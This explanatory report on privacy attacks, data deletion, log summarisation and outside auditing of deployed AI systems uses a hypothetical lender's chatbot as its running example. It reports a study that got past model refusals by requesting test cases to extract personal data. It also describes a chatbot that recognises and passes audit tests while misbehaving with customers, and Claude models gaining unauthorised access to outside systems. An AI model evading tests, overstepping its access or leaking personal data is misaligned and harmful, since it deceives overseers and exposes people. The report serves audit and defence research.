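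Fu and colleagues then built imitation models, updated them repeatedly, and trained a neural network to recognise how a model's confidence in a record changes when the record is added to or removed from the training data. They report that this attack did much better than the simple attacks on three language models and three image classifiers. Hiding the models' probabilities or training with differential privacy reduced the leakage but often made the models less useful.

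The attack needs answers from many versions of a model, and some companies provide access to them. OpenAI, for instance, has offered programmers dated versions of its models. The dates when a person's data entered and left the training data can be sensitive. Fu and colleagues give the example of someone whose health questions are added to the training data during an illness and removed later at her request. Anyone who recovered both dates would learn roughly when she had been ill.

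### Checking that deleted data has gone

When a borrower asks the lender to delete her data, removing her row from the database does not change a model that has already learned from it. The lender can retrain the model from scratch without her record, which removes the record's influence, or use machine unlearning, which adjusts the existing model to cancel out the record's effect. One unlearning method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse for that record so that the model fits it less well. This takes less computation than retraining, but it may leave traces of the record in the model.

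The lender could use canaries to look for traces of deleted data. It would add 2,000 invented borrowers to the training data for a test copy of the model, then delete 1,000 of them through its normal process. It would then run a membership attack on all 2,000 and on 1,000 others that it had never included. Suppose the attack flags 300 of the canaries the lender kept, 60 of those it deleted and 10 of those it never included. Deletion has then removed most of the evidence but not all. If the attack flags only 10 of the deleted canaries, it has found no trace of them, but a stronger attack still might.

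In the example from Fu and colleagues, the model's confidence in the deleted record kept fluctuating through later updates. This does not show that the record still influenced the model, because confidence in a record the model had never processed could fluctuate too. They studied whether an outsider can tell when a record was deleted, not whether its influence remains.

Deletion can even expose the person who asked for it. Fu and colleagues cite several earlier attacks that identify a deleted record by comparing the model before and after the deletion. If the lender retrained its model for each request, anyone with access to both versions could look for the one person on whose record the model's loss had risen. Michel and colleagues' analysis suggests that a change is harder to detect in a larger batch, so handling many requests in one quarterly update would help. But unusual borrowers would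 remain easier to detect than others, and some people would wait three months for deletion.

### What production models have leaked

The results so far come from models that researchers trained or fine-tuned for their experiments. Most of these methods don't work on closed commercial models because, as Marek and colleagues explain, the models don't provide probabilities detailed enough for strong membership attacks, and their developers don't disclose the training data. Testers can still check whether these models' answers contain real people's details.

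*Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much personal data leaked from three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS) and two DeepSeek models. Because models often refuse direct requests for personal data, the researchers asked each model to write a program that handled such data, and then to write test cases for it, which need sample names, email addresses or passwords. They made 6,000 requests for test cases per model. Another language model removed obviously invented details, and the researchers searched GitHub for the rest. They counted a detail as a leak only if it appeared there between 1 and 100 times and reviewers judged from the context that it was real personal information.

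| Average per model | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for test cases | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Requests accepted | 3,642 | 4,146 |
| Plausible details | 1,489 | 1,457 |
| Details with 1 to 100 matches on GitHub | 302 | 195 |
| Details confirmed by reviewers | 106 | 80 |

The confirmed details amount to 1.8% of requests for OpenAI's models and 1.3% for DeepSeek's. Most of the leaks depended on the indirect approach. When the researchers left out the test cases, they recovered only 23% of the leaks the full method had found. A vendor that checks only whether its model refuses direct requests would miss most of these leaks.

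Ge and colleagues call their count a conservative minimum, because some of the code that the models learned from may no longer be online. But the count could also be too high, because they searched GitHub in place of the training data, which nobody outside the companies can inspect, and a match does not prove that the model memorised the detail from there. For OpenAI's models, the highest rate was for dates of birth, at 5% of requests. A model that invents a plausible date will sometimes match a real person's by chance, which is very unlikely with a full email address or a secret key. A useful control would be to run made-up details of each kind through the same search and review and count how many pass by coincidence.

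These percentages are not comparable with the laboratory results. They count details that appeared in answers, without a comparison group of known non-members, so they give no false positive rate and no lower bound on epsilon. They also cover only five models, and OpenAI has since released several newer ones. A company that builds on a newer model would have to repeat the requests to find out whether that model leaks more or less. It would also have to report refusals separately, because a model that refuses more often can leak less without having memorised any less.

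## Conflicts between record-keeping, explanation and privacy

Personal data can leak from an operator's monitoring records as well as from its models. The lender needs a log of what people entered and what its systems did to investigate a drift alarm or a complaint. Its explanations can also expose personal data, and deleting one person's data can change a model used to advise other people.

### What a log reveals

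Suppose the lender keeps every conversation with Sam, its website chatbot, and replaces customers' names with random codes before showing the log to an outside auditor. In one entry, customer 8841 asks at 2:14 a.m. on 3 March how to postpone a payment, because the hospital has cut her night shifts. A colleague from her ward could probably work out who she is from these details, even though the code doesn't identify her.

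Rao and colleagues list the conflict between reviewing logs and protecting privacy among the barriers to monitoring. A participant in NIST's workshops asked how to review system logs "in a privacy preserving manner". The report also cites research on AI agents by Chan and colleagues, who warn that the timestamps and activity details an incident report might contain could identify users even when an identifier alone would not. Sharing logs without consent may also be illegal, or break a promise to a business customer. None of this evidence measures how often outsiders could identify people from AI logs.

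The lender has four main ways to reduce the risk, and each makes monitoring harder.

| Remedy | Applied to Sam's conversations | What the monitor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter retention | Delete the text after six months | The link between what customers asked and whether they repaid a year later |
| Aggregation | Show staff only summaries of large groups | Single serious cases, and a way to check the summaries |
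| Added noise | Put random errors into published counts | Small groups and fine comparisons |
| Restricted access | Let two named investigators read the text | Outside scrutiny, and other staff who might notice a problem |

The lender could delete the text but keep the date, the topic and the version of Sam. It could still monitor trends, but could not check a later complaint about what Sam had said.

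### How Clio summarises conversations

Clio is a system that the AI developer Anthropic built to study how people use its Claude models without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details.
2. Software turns one of these answers into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and groups conversations with similar numbers.
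3. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model reads a sample of answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy for staff to browse.

If the lender used such a system, the hospital worker's conversation might become one of 340 grouped under "Customers asking to postpone a payment after losing working hours". Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost about $49.

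A model checked the privacy protections on 5,000 conversations by rating text from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (not identifiable). About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, and about 1.5% did after the first step. No group description scored 3 or below. The rating model had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, but the private examples in that test were clean descriptions with invented private details inserted. The test is therefore weaker evidence that the model catches details that identify someone only to people who already know them.

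Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between privacy and detail. Clio may miss discussions of some public figures or organisations, and it cannot find an isolated case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore turns off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results to accounts. This version uncovered a network of automated accounts generating search-engine spam, although no individual conversation broke the rules. An operator that wants to act against particular users has to protect privacy by restricting access instead of aggregating data.

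Aggregation also makes mistakes harder to find. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups each used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. A badly worded question could sort conversations into misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to check. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some that worked there still produced misleading results on Claude data. The lender could make the same mistake with a badly worded question. If it asked what Sam did wrong in each conversation, the model would probably find a fault in every one.

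### Can anyone trace a summary back to a person?

The most obvious danger is that a summary will quote private details from its sources. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 artificial conversations. Summaries that quoted examples exposed planted strings in 50 of the 52 conversation groups that contained them. The leaks stopped when Mehta published only groups of at least 25 conversations and blanked out text that looked like contact details or planted strings. This worked partly because the filter was designed to catch the kinds of strings that had been planted.

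It also removed 22 of the 54 groups. Those 22 held only about 7% of the planted strings, so they were probably small. The lender would keep its summary of common questions about repayments but might lose the first few reports of a new kind of fraud.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a stronger attacker, who can add conversations to the data that Clio analyses. They ran a local copy of Clio on public chats mixed with invented medical conversations. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease. When the copy used Claude models, the attacker identified the disease for 34% of 100 targets, or 39% with a language model's help. Guessing from the known facts alone succeeded for 22%. With Qwen models, the attacker's success rates were 71% and 81%.

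An attacker who named a target's disease only when a summary appeared to contain it gave an answer for 17% of targets with Claude models and 65% with Qwen. All the answers were correct for Claude, and all but one for Qwen. Larger datasets gave more protection. With Claude models and five known symptoms, the attacker extracted the disease for 26% of targets in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000. A lender with a few thousand chatbot conversations could therefore be more exposed than Anthropic.

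Clio's final check flagged none of the 163 descriptions from which the attacker had extracted a disease, and rated more than half of them 5 out of 5. The model's stated reason was that age, gender and symptoms are common details. Such details may not let a stranger identify the person, but a relative or colleague could already know enough to do so.

An outside audit of the real system's output was more reassuring. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), testers at Imperial College London had two weeks to try to identify users from the pilot's published groups. They identified nobody, but linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description contained phrases distinctive of that project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially, which will hide more small groups from researchers.

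The Imperial audit does not rule out the attack that Annamalai and colleagues tested, because the testers worked only from finished results and could not add conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult for the likely reward, because the attacker would not know a study's dates in advance and the added conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues respond that outside researchers, or people they know, could have the necessary details, but they did not attack the live system, so its vulnerability is unknown.

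### Adding noise to the summaries

Google's Urania (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) does a similar job to Clio but protects each conversation with differential privacy. It adds noise when it groups conversations. It then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation and adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes a group's description receives only the top keywords, so a detail from one conversation is very unlikely to reach it. Kairouz worked on both Urania and the attack on Clio.

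The protection mainly reduces the share of topics that Urania covers. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those found by a version of Clio without formal guarantees. At the loosest privacy setting, with a total epsilon of about 17, Urania covered 72% of those topics and produced about 3,700 groups. At the strictest, with an epsilon of about 5, it covered 8% and produced about 300. Even so, language models acting as judges usually preferred Urania's individual summaries.

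The attack on Clio was less successful against a version of Urania, even though Urania's privacy guarantee was weak. Annamalai and colleagues found that 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were correct at an epsilon of 25 and 58% to 100% at an epsilon of 50, compared with 100% for Clio. Both epsilons are far too high to guarantee meaningful protection.

Large datasets make strong guarantees more practical. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used Urania on 2.1 million live Gemini conversations with a total epsilon of at most 0.04. One conversation could therefore make any result at most about 4% more likely. For a simple count, the usual method adds a typical error of:

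typical error ≈ 1/ε = 1/0.04 = 25 conversations

An error of 25 hardly matters in a group of 50,000 but is half of a group of 50. If Sam had 2,000 conversations a month on 40 topics, the average topic would have only 50 conversations. Tucker-Ray and colleagues say that even with Google's much larger dataset, the noise ruled out precise comparisons of the language people used for different purposes.

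Both Google studies protect single conversations rather than people. A customer who talks to Sam ten times has a total epsilon ten times as high as for one conversation. Noise can also hide combinations of facts. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method, notes that earlier research mostly releases each attribute separately. The lender could then learn roughly how many conversations were complaints and how many were in Spanish, but not how many complaints were in Spanish. Neither kind of summary protects the original log, which stays on the operator's servers until someone deletes it.

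### How explanations expose data

An explanation can reveal a score that a lender meant to keep private. For example, anyone who knows that the average score is 600 can add an applicant's SHAP values of −45, −25 and +10 to get her score of 540.

Explanations can also help an attacker with membership inference, because some of them reflect a model's extra confidence in the records it learned from. In a logistic regression, for example, a small change in input j changes the predicted probability p at the rate:

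sensitivity to input j = p(1 − p) × wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the model's weight for that input. At a probability of 0.90, p(1 − p) is 0.09, but at 0.98 it is 0.0196. Every sensitivity is therefore about 4.6 times smaller for the more confident prediction. Unusually small attributions can suggest that a record was in the training data.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that explanations based on how sensitive a model's output is to its inputs can leak a significant amount of information about individual training records. Perturbation-based explanations, which alter inputs and measure how the output changes, are more resistant, according to the review *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These methods test the model on artificial cases unlike the training data, which can also make the explanations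 less faithful to the model. The review also reports that higher-quality feature attributions tended to leak more, so a lender that switches to a more faithful method should repeat its privacy tests.

Explanations can reveal more than membership. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (2022) describes attacks that infer a person's race or sex from an explanation, even when the developer has left those attributes out of the model. The attacks worked better with explanations alone than with predictions alone. *DeepLeak* (2026) cites research that reconstructed people's inputs from their Shapley values. So the lender can't treat a log of SHAP values as anonymous just because it has deleted the applications.

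Counterfactual advice can leak data even more directly. If the lender copies the nearest accepted case from its training data, the letter discloses a real borrower's debt and income.

A single refusal letter that gives the applicant two or three reasons without figures reveals much less to an attacker than a website that explains any application on request. Restricting access in this way has little effect on the lender's own monitoring because its staff can still use the full attributions, but outside auditors would need special access.

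Adding noise to explanations harms applicants more than it harms the monitor. Suppose the lender adds random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points to every SHAP value. The error in an average over 10,000 applicants is only about 0.1 points. But an applicant whose income added 10 points to her score would have about a 16% chance of being told that it had lowered the score. The lender would also have to reuse the same error each time she asked, because otherwise she could remove most of the noise by averaging the answers.

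Publishing only averages protects individuals better, but it doesn't explain any individual decision. DeepLeak also cites evidence that explanations of a whole model can reveal whether a person's data was used to train it. The lender could also delete individual attributions after calculating monthly averages, but then it could not check later whether a change had affected only younger applicants.

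Another option is to add the noise during training. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) presents stronger attacks on feature attributions and studies private training as a defence. The privacy guarantee from this training also covers an explanation calculated only from the model and the applicant's own data. However, many SHAP programs also use a sample of other people's records, which the guarantee does not cover if they come from the training data. Private training can also make the model less accurate, especially for unusual borrowers.

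### When deletion invalidates someone else's advice

If a lender deletes a borrower's data at her request and retrains its model without it, the new model may reject applicants who followed advice based on the old one. *Towards Bridging the Gaps* (Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju, 2023) describes this as a conflict between one person's right to deletion and another's right to a usable explanation.

For example, a decision tree might accept a group of similar applicants if at least 79% of past borrowers in that group repaid. If eight of ten repaid, the rate is 80% and the tree accepts the group. If one of those eight has her record deleted, the rate falls to seven out of nine, or 78%, and advice to join that group no longer leads to acceptance. In a group of 1,000 with the same initial rate, one such deletion would lower it only to 79.98%. Deletions are therefore most likely to invalidate advice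 that depends on a few past borrowers.

*On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten* (2022) measures the damage in two ways. The first is whether the old advice still works. The second is how far new advice would be from the old:

change in advice = ‖x′ − x′(ω)‖

Here x′ is the profile the person was told to reach under the old model, and x′(ω) is the profile recalculated for a model trained on the remaining records. If an applicant needed two fewer credit applications before the deletion and three fewer after it, the change is 1. The paper derives upper limits for both measures, which a lender can use to check how badly deletions could affect its advice.

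Krishna and colleagues propose giving applicants advice that stays valid even after the worst set of data deletions. They prove that this is possible for linear models and some non-linear ones, with a limit on the size of the changes the advice requires. The lender keeps its model and monitoring unchanged, but applicants may have to make larger changes so that other people can have their data deleted.

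Private training could reduce this conflict too. Suppose training with the borrower's record has a 5% chance of producing a model that refuses a given advised profile. With an epsilon of 0.1 and a negligible δ, the chance after her deletion is at most 5.5% (5% × e^0.1). With an epsilon of 2, it could be as high as 37%. Ten deletions together would multiply epsilon by ten, so only a very strict guarantee would protect advice against many deletion requests. The noise this requires could make the model much less accurate.

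Keeping records for less time would make deletions more predictable. If the lender removed every loan record after three years instead of five, fewer borrowers would have data left to delete, and the lender could test outstanding advice before each planned removal. But it would have fewer defaults for training and monitoring the model. If the lender kept only totals, it would avoid most deletion requests but could not retrain its model or test individual advice.

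To investigate a loan refusal from March, a lender needs the version of the model it used then, which may have learned from records the lender has since deleted. The lender could restrict that version to staff who handle complaints, but the deleted records would still influence the model. If the lender kept only the written explanation, nobody could later change the applicant's inputs to test whether the stated reasons were true.

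## Outside audits of systems in use

Suppose an applicant complains that the lender gave false reasons for refusing her in March, and the lender hires an outside auditor to investigate. The auditor needs the model that scored her, which the lender keeps under restricted access. The lender could hand over the saved model, share only its logs, or let the auditor only submit test applications to the current version, and each choice limits what the auditor can find out.

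### What each kind of access can establish

| Access | What the auditor can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Submit cases, change one detail at a time, compare the answers | Which version answered, and how real customers fare |
| Logs | Sample real decisions and the reasons given for them | Anything the operator did not record or did not hand over |
| Model internals | Run a saved version on any input and examine its parameters and internal activity | How staff use the model and what surrounds it |
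| Staff-like access | Read internal documents, question employees, follow up surprises | Whatever employees don't know or won't say |

An auditor who can only query a system can still prove that a fault exists, for example by submitting applications that are identical except for the title "Mr" or "Mrs" and finding clearly different referral rates. But the auditor can't learn from queries that a product team uses the scores to set interest rates, and can't run the strongest privacy attacks, some of which need the model's parameters.

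Auditors sometimes need information that more technical access would not give them. With the saved March model, the auditor could work out which inputs lowered the applicant's score. But the lender took the reasons in her letter from a list that staff wrote at launch, and the model file would not show this. The auditor would have to compare the letter with the model, or ask whoever maintains the letters.

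Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a similar case for looking beyond the model. It argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a large AI model, shortly before release, miss too much. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses the model internally, long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Apollo, which tests models for deception, wants to be an embedded evaluator and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the point about procedures also applies to the lender.

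Staff-like access can also take several forms. When METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. In an interview, an employee can point the auditor to a document that nobody thought to provide, although the auditor still has to check what the employee said.

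### How many checks are enough

Suppose the auditor wants to show that fewer than 1% of the lender's refusal letters give a false reason. The auditor draws letters at random and checks each against the model that made the decision. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent checks all come out clean is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

For 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of reasons are false, the chance of finding no false reasons in n checks must be no more than 5% when 1% of reasons are false. So n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298.1, which rounds up to 299. If the auditor finds one false reason among the 299, the result no longer supports the claim. A plan that allows one false reason needs more checks, and the auditor must choose it before starting.

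| Failure rate to rule out | Checks needed with no failures | Checks needed with one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | About 4,740 |

A system that meets the 1% standard can easily fail this test. If 0.5% of the letters are wrong, the chance of 299 clean checks is only 22%. The auditor would need a larger sample to tell such a system from one that breaks the standard. The auditor also needs more clean checks, 373 instead of 299, if the reviewer notices only 80% of false reasons, because a failure rate of 1% then looks like 0.8%.

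The sample also has to represent the people the auditor cares about. If young applicants receive 5% of the letters, a random sample of 299 will include about 15 letters to them. Fifteen clean checks rule out only a failure rate above 18%. To reach the same conclusion about young applicants, the auditor would need a separate sample of 299 of their letters. Submitting 299 slightly reworded copies of one application would not help, because the copies would probably succeed or fail together.

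The conclusion applies only to the system that produced the sample. If the lender installs a new model halfway through, after 150 clean checks, the auditor can rule out a failure rate above 2% for the old version. Those checks are evidence about the new version only if the auditor can show that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. A lender that retrains every quarter therefore needs a new sample every quarter, or a faster way to check whether the letters still match the model.

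### What a sample of logs can miss

Random sampling works well for finding common faults but badly for finding rare, serious ones. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them.

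Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, staff discovered a set the search had missed that contained a fourth incident. They then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

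If an auditor had drawn 299 of the unflagged transcripts at random and found nothing, the result would have ruled out only a rate of bad transcripts of 1% or more. Up to 4.7 million could still have been bad. Anthropic's targeted search was the better method for such rare events, but it depended on the first stage detecting the right signs. The search found all four known incidents, which is somewhat reassuring, though four is a small test. The missed set of transcripts also shows why an auditor should check how the operator assembled the logs before sampling them.

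### Detecting a changed model behind the same name

A lender that uses a vendor's language model may not know when the vendor has changed it. Its auditor can look for changes by asking the same questions repeatedly:

1. Write a fixed set of questions, including some with short answers and some on which the model is often undecided.
2. Ask each one many times while the version is known, with the same instructions and settings every time.
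3. Split these answers into two batches and compare them, to measure how much they vary by chance.
4. Repeat the questions on a schedule and compare each new batch with the reference answers.
5. If the difference exceeds the chance variation, repeat the test before concluding that something changed.

An early study showed that asking a model the same questions over time can reveal changes, but that the results can be hard to interpret. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code.

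The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number tested in the first version of the study was prime. The March model nearly always answered that a number was prime, and the June model nearly always answered that it wasn't, so a change in the usual answer looked like a collapse in mathematical ability. Both models are long out of use, but the lessons for test design still apply. The questions should include cases with opposite correct answers, and the tester should distinguish a change in format from a change in decision.

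Later researchers turned the comparison of outputs into a formal test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how similar pairs of answers to the same question are, for instance by counting the characters that match at each position. They then calculate:

difference = mean similarity(old, old) + mean similarity(new, new) − 2 × mean similarity(old, new)

If the model hasn't changed, an old answer should resemble a new one as much as it resembles another old one, and the difference should be close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 among old answers, 0.62 among new answers and 0.56 between old and new answers. The difference is 0.60 + 0.62 − (2 × 0.56) = 0.10. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and recalculates the difference each time. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles give 0.10 or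 more, the change is probably real.

Gao and colleagues applied their test to companies selling access to Meta's open Llama models in summer 2024. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers with a different distribution from the one produced by the model files Meta had released. Those companies may have substituted another model, but storing the parameters less precisely or using different settings to pick each word could also change the distribution. Outsiders have no released files for a closed model, so they can only compare the service's answers with its past ones.

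Random variation makes small changes hard to detect without many runs. Suppose the model referred a test application to staff in 30 of 100 runs last month and 36 of 100 this month. The standard error of the difference is about 6.6 percentage points, so the six-point rise could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 runs in each month, the standard error falls to 2.1 points, and the same rise is unlikely to be due to chance. A weekly test at the 5% level will raise two or three false alarms a year, so the auditor needs a stricter threshold.

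Some services report the probability the model assigned to each token it wrote, and auditors can use these probabilities to detect small changes more cheaply than by comparing text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin and colleagues (2025) tracked the average probabilities of a single output token and could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. But many vendors don't provide these probabilities. A test this sensitive will also detect changes that make no difference to any applicant, so after an alarm the auditor would have to test the system's decisions.

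A vendor that wanted to hide a change could send only some requests to the new model. If one request in ten goes to it, the average difference shrinks to a tenth and the auditor needs about 100 times as many answers to detect it. Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based on text alone struggled to detect such partial substitution. They suggested having secure hardware certify which model is running. Without such a certificate, the auditor can show that a service's behaviour changed, but usually needs the vendor's records to learn why.

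### Systems that behave differently when tested

All of this arithmetic assumes that a system treats a test like any other case, but some systems do not. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran their full emission controls when their software recognised a laboratory test, and researchers found much higher emissions when they measured the cars on the road. A language model can also behave differently when tested, without anyone having programmed it to, because test questions often look unlike ordinary requests. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested.

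Suppose the lender's chatbot recognises nine out of ten test conversations and gives no false information in those, but gives it in 5% of all other conversations. Its failure rate in the audit will be about 0.5%, so it has a 22% chance of passing all 299 checks. If it passes, the auditor would certify a failure rate below 1%, although the real rate for customers is 5%.

Developers treat this as a limit on their tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Experience in use can therefore partly make up for the weakness of tests, but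 only for problems that somebody would notice.

An auditor can make tests harder to recognise by copying the wording, length and mistakes of real requests, and by submitting the tests through ordinary accounts at ordinary times. The auditor can also compare the results with a sample of logged conversations. If the chatbot gives false information in 0.5% of test conversations and 5% of logged ones, the tests are unreliable whatever the cause. Access to a model's reasoning text can also help, because the text sometimes includes a statement that the request may be a test. The absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test, because reasoning text can leave out what influenced an answer.

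### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, two leading developers began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members work with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto their published conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive information.

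OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| Assessor | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | Anthropic can require some redactions |
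| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers the selected run, within agreed access |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well the company's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour | Cannot publish results on models used only inside OpenAI |
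| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fell short of the pledge.

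Transluce has six weeks of access to a handful of models, starting in early December. It can read their raw reasoning text, a large number of transcripts from training and testing, and some internal evaluations. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. In Apollo's longer pilot, six people work inside the company for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Both organisations can tell the public how restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will also publish which requests OpenAI refused.

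These assessments concern the safety of advanced models. None of the published scopes includes testing whether a model leaks personal data or whether an applicant got a true explanation, so a lender could not rely on them for either. The lender could still use their terms in its own audits, particularly the auditor's right to publish a list of refused requests, which lets readers see what the auditor wanted to examine but could not.

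One-off pilots also go out of date as models change. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and to information about how it monitored AI use. METR designed the exercise to assess companies at regular intervals, independently of their public releases. Regular assessments suit a system that changes between releases better than a single review does, although problems could still arise and disappear between assessments.

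### What evaluators can and cannot publish

Redaction can make an audit's conclusions hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that evidence had been redacted and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see how much is missing, but they can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR acknowledged that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

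Withheld evidence can also change an audit's conclusion. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the internal version of a report that Anthropic had published in shortened form. Examples missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but it made no redactions, so the public at least learned that the missing examples mattered.

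Another section of that report shows what a public version can leave out. Anthropic had written publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but suggested more certainty than Anthropic had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

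There are still good reasons to redact some evidence. Anthropic points out that some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. It said the redactions in METR's November assessment removed information that could accelerate other developers. If METR had published a method for training models faster, the audit might have increased the risk it was meant to assess. An auditor of the lender's chatbot would have a simpler reason to withhold evidence, because the transcripts contain customers' private details.

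Confidentiality also affects how much an evaluator gets to see, because a company that expects everything it shares to become public will share less. METR (2026) therefore sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These precautions give a company fewer grounds for refusing access, but they don't help readers of the published report.

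*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, not just a verdict. Other companies could then copy practices that work, outside scientists could reach their own conclusions, and everyone could judge how well the evaluator did. Cotra accepts that protecting intellectual property makes full disclosure impossible. Her argument is especially strong for loss-of-control risk, where she thinks companies' claims are still too vague to verify. A count of false refusal letters needs less supporting evidence, because another auditor could repeat the count.

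Who decides on a redaction, and why, may matter as much as how much is redacted. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body outside management can compare them with the redacted version. A stronger arrangement would have someone with no tie to the company make that comparison and report publicly whether the redactions made the findings look better.

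### Independence when the company controls access

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. METR meets a stricter financial standard by taking no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The companies do give it access to models and let it use them for free. Transluce is also unpaid for its pilot, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

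Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted.

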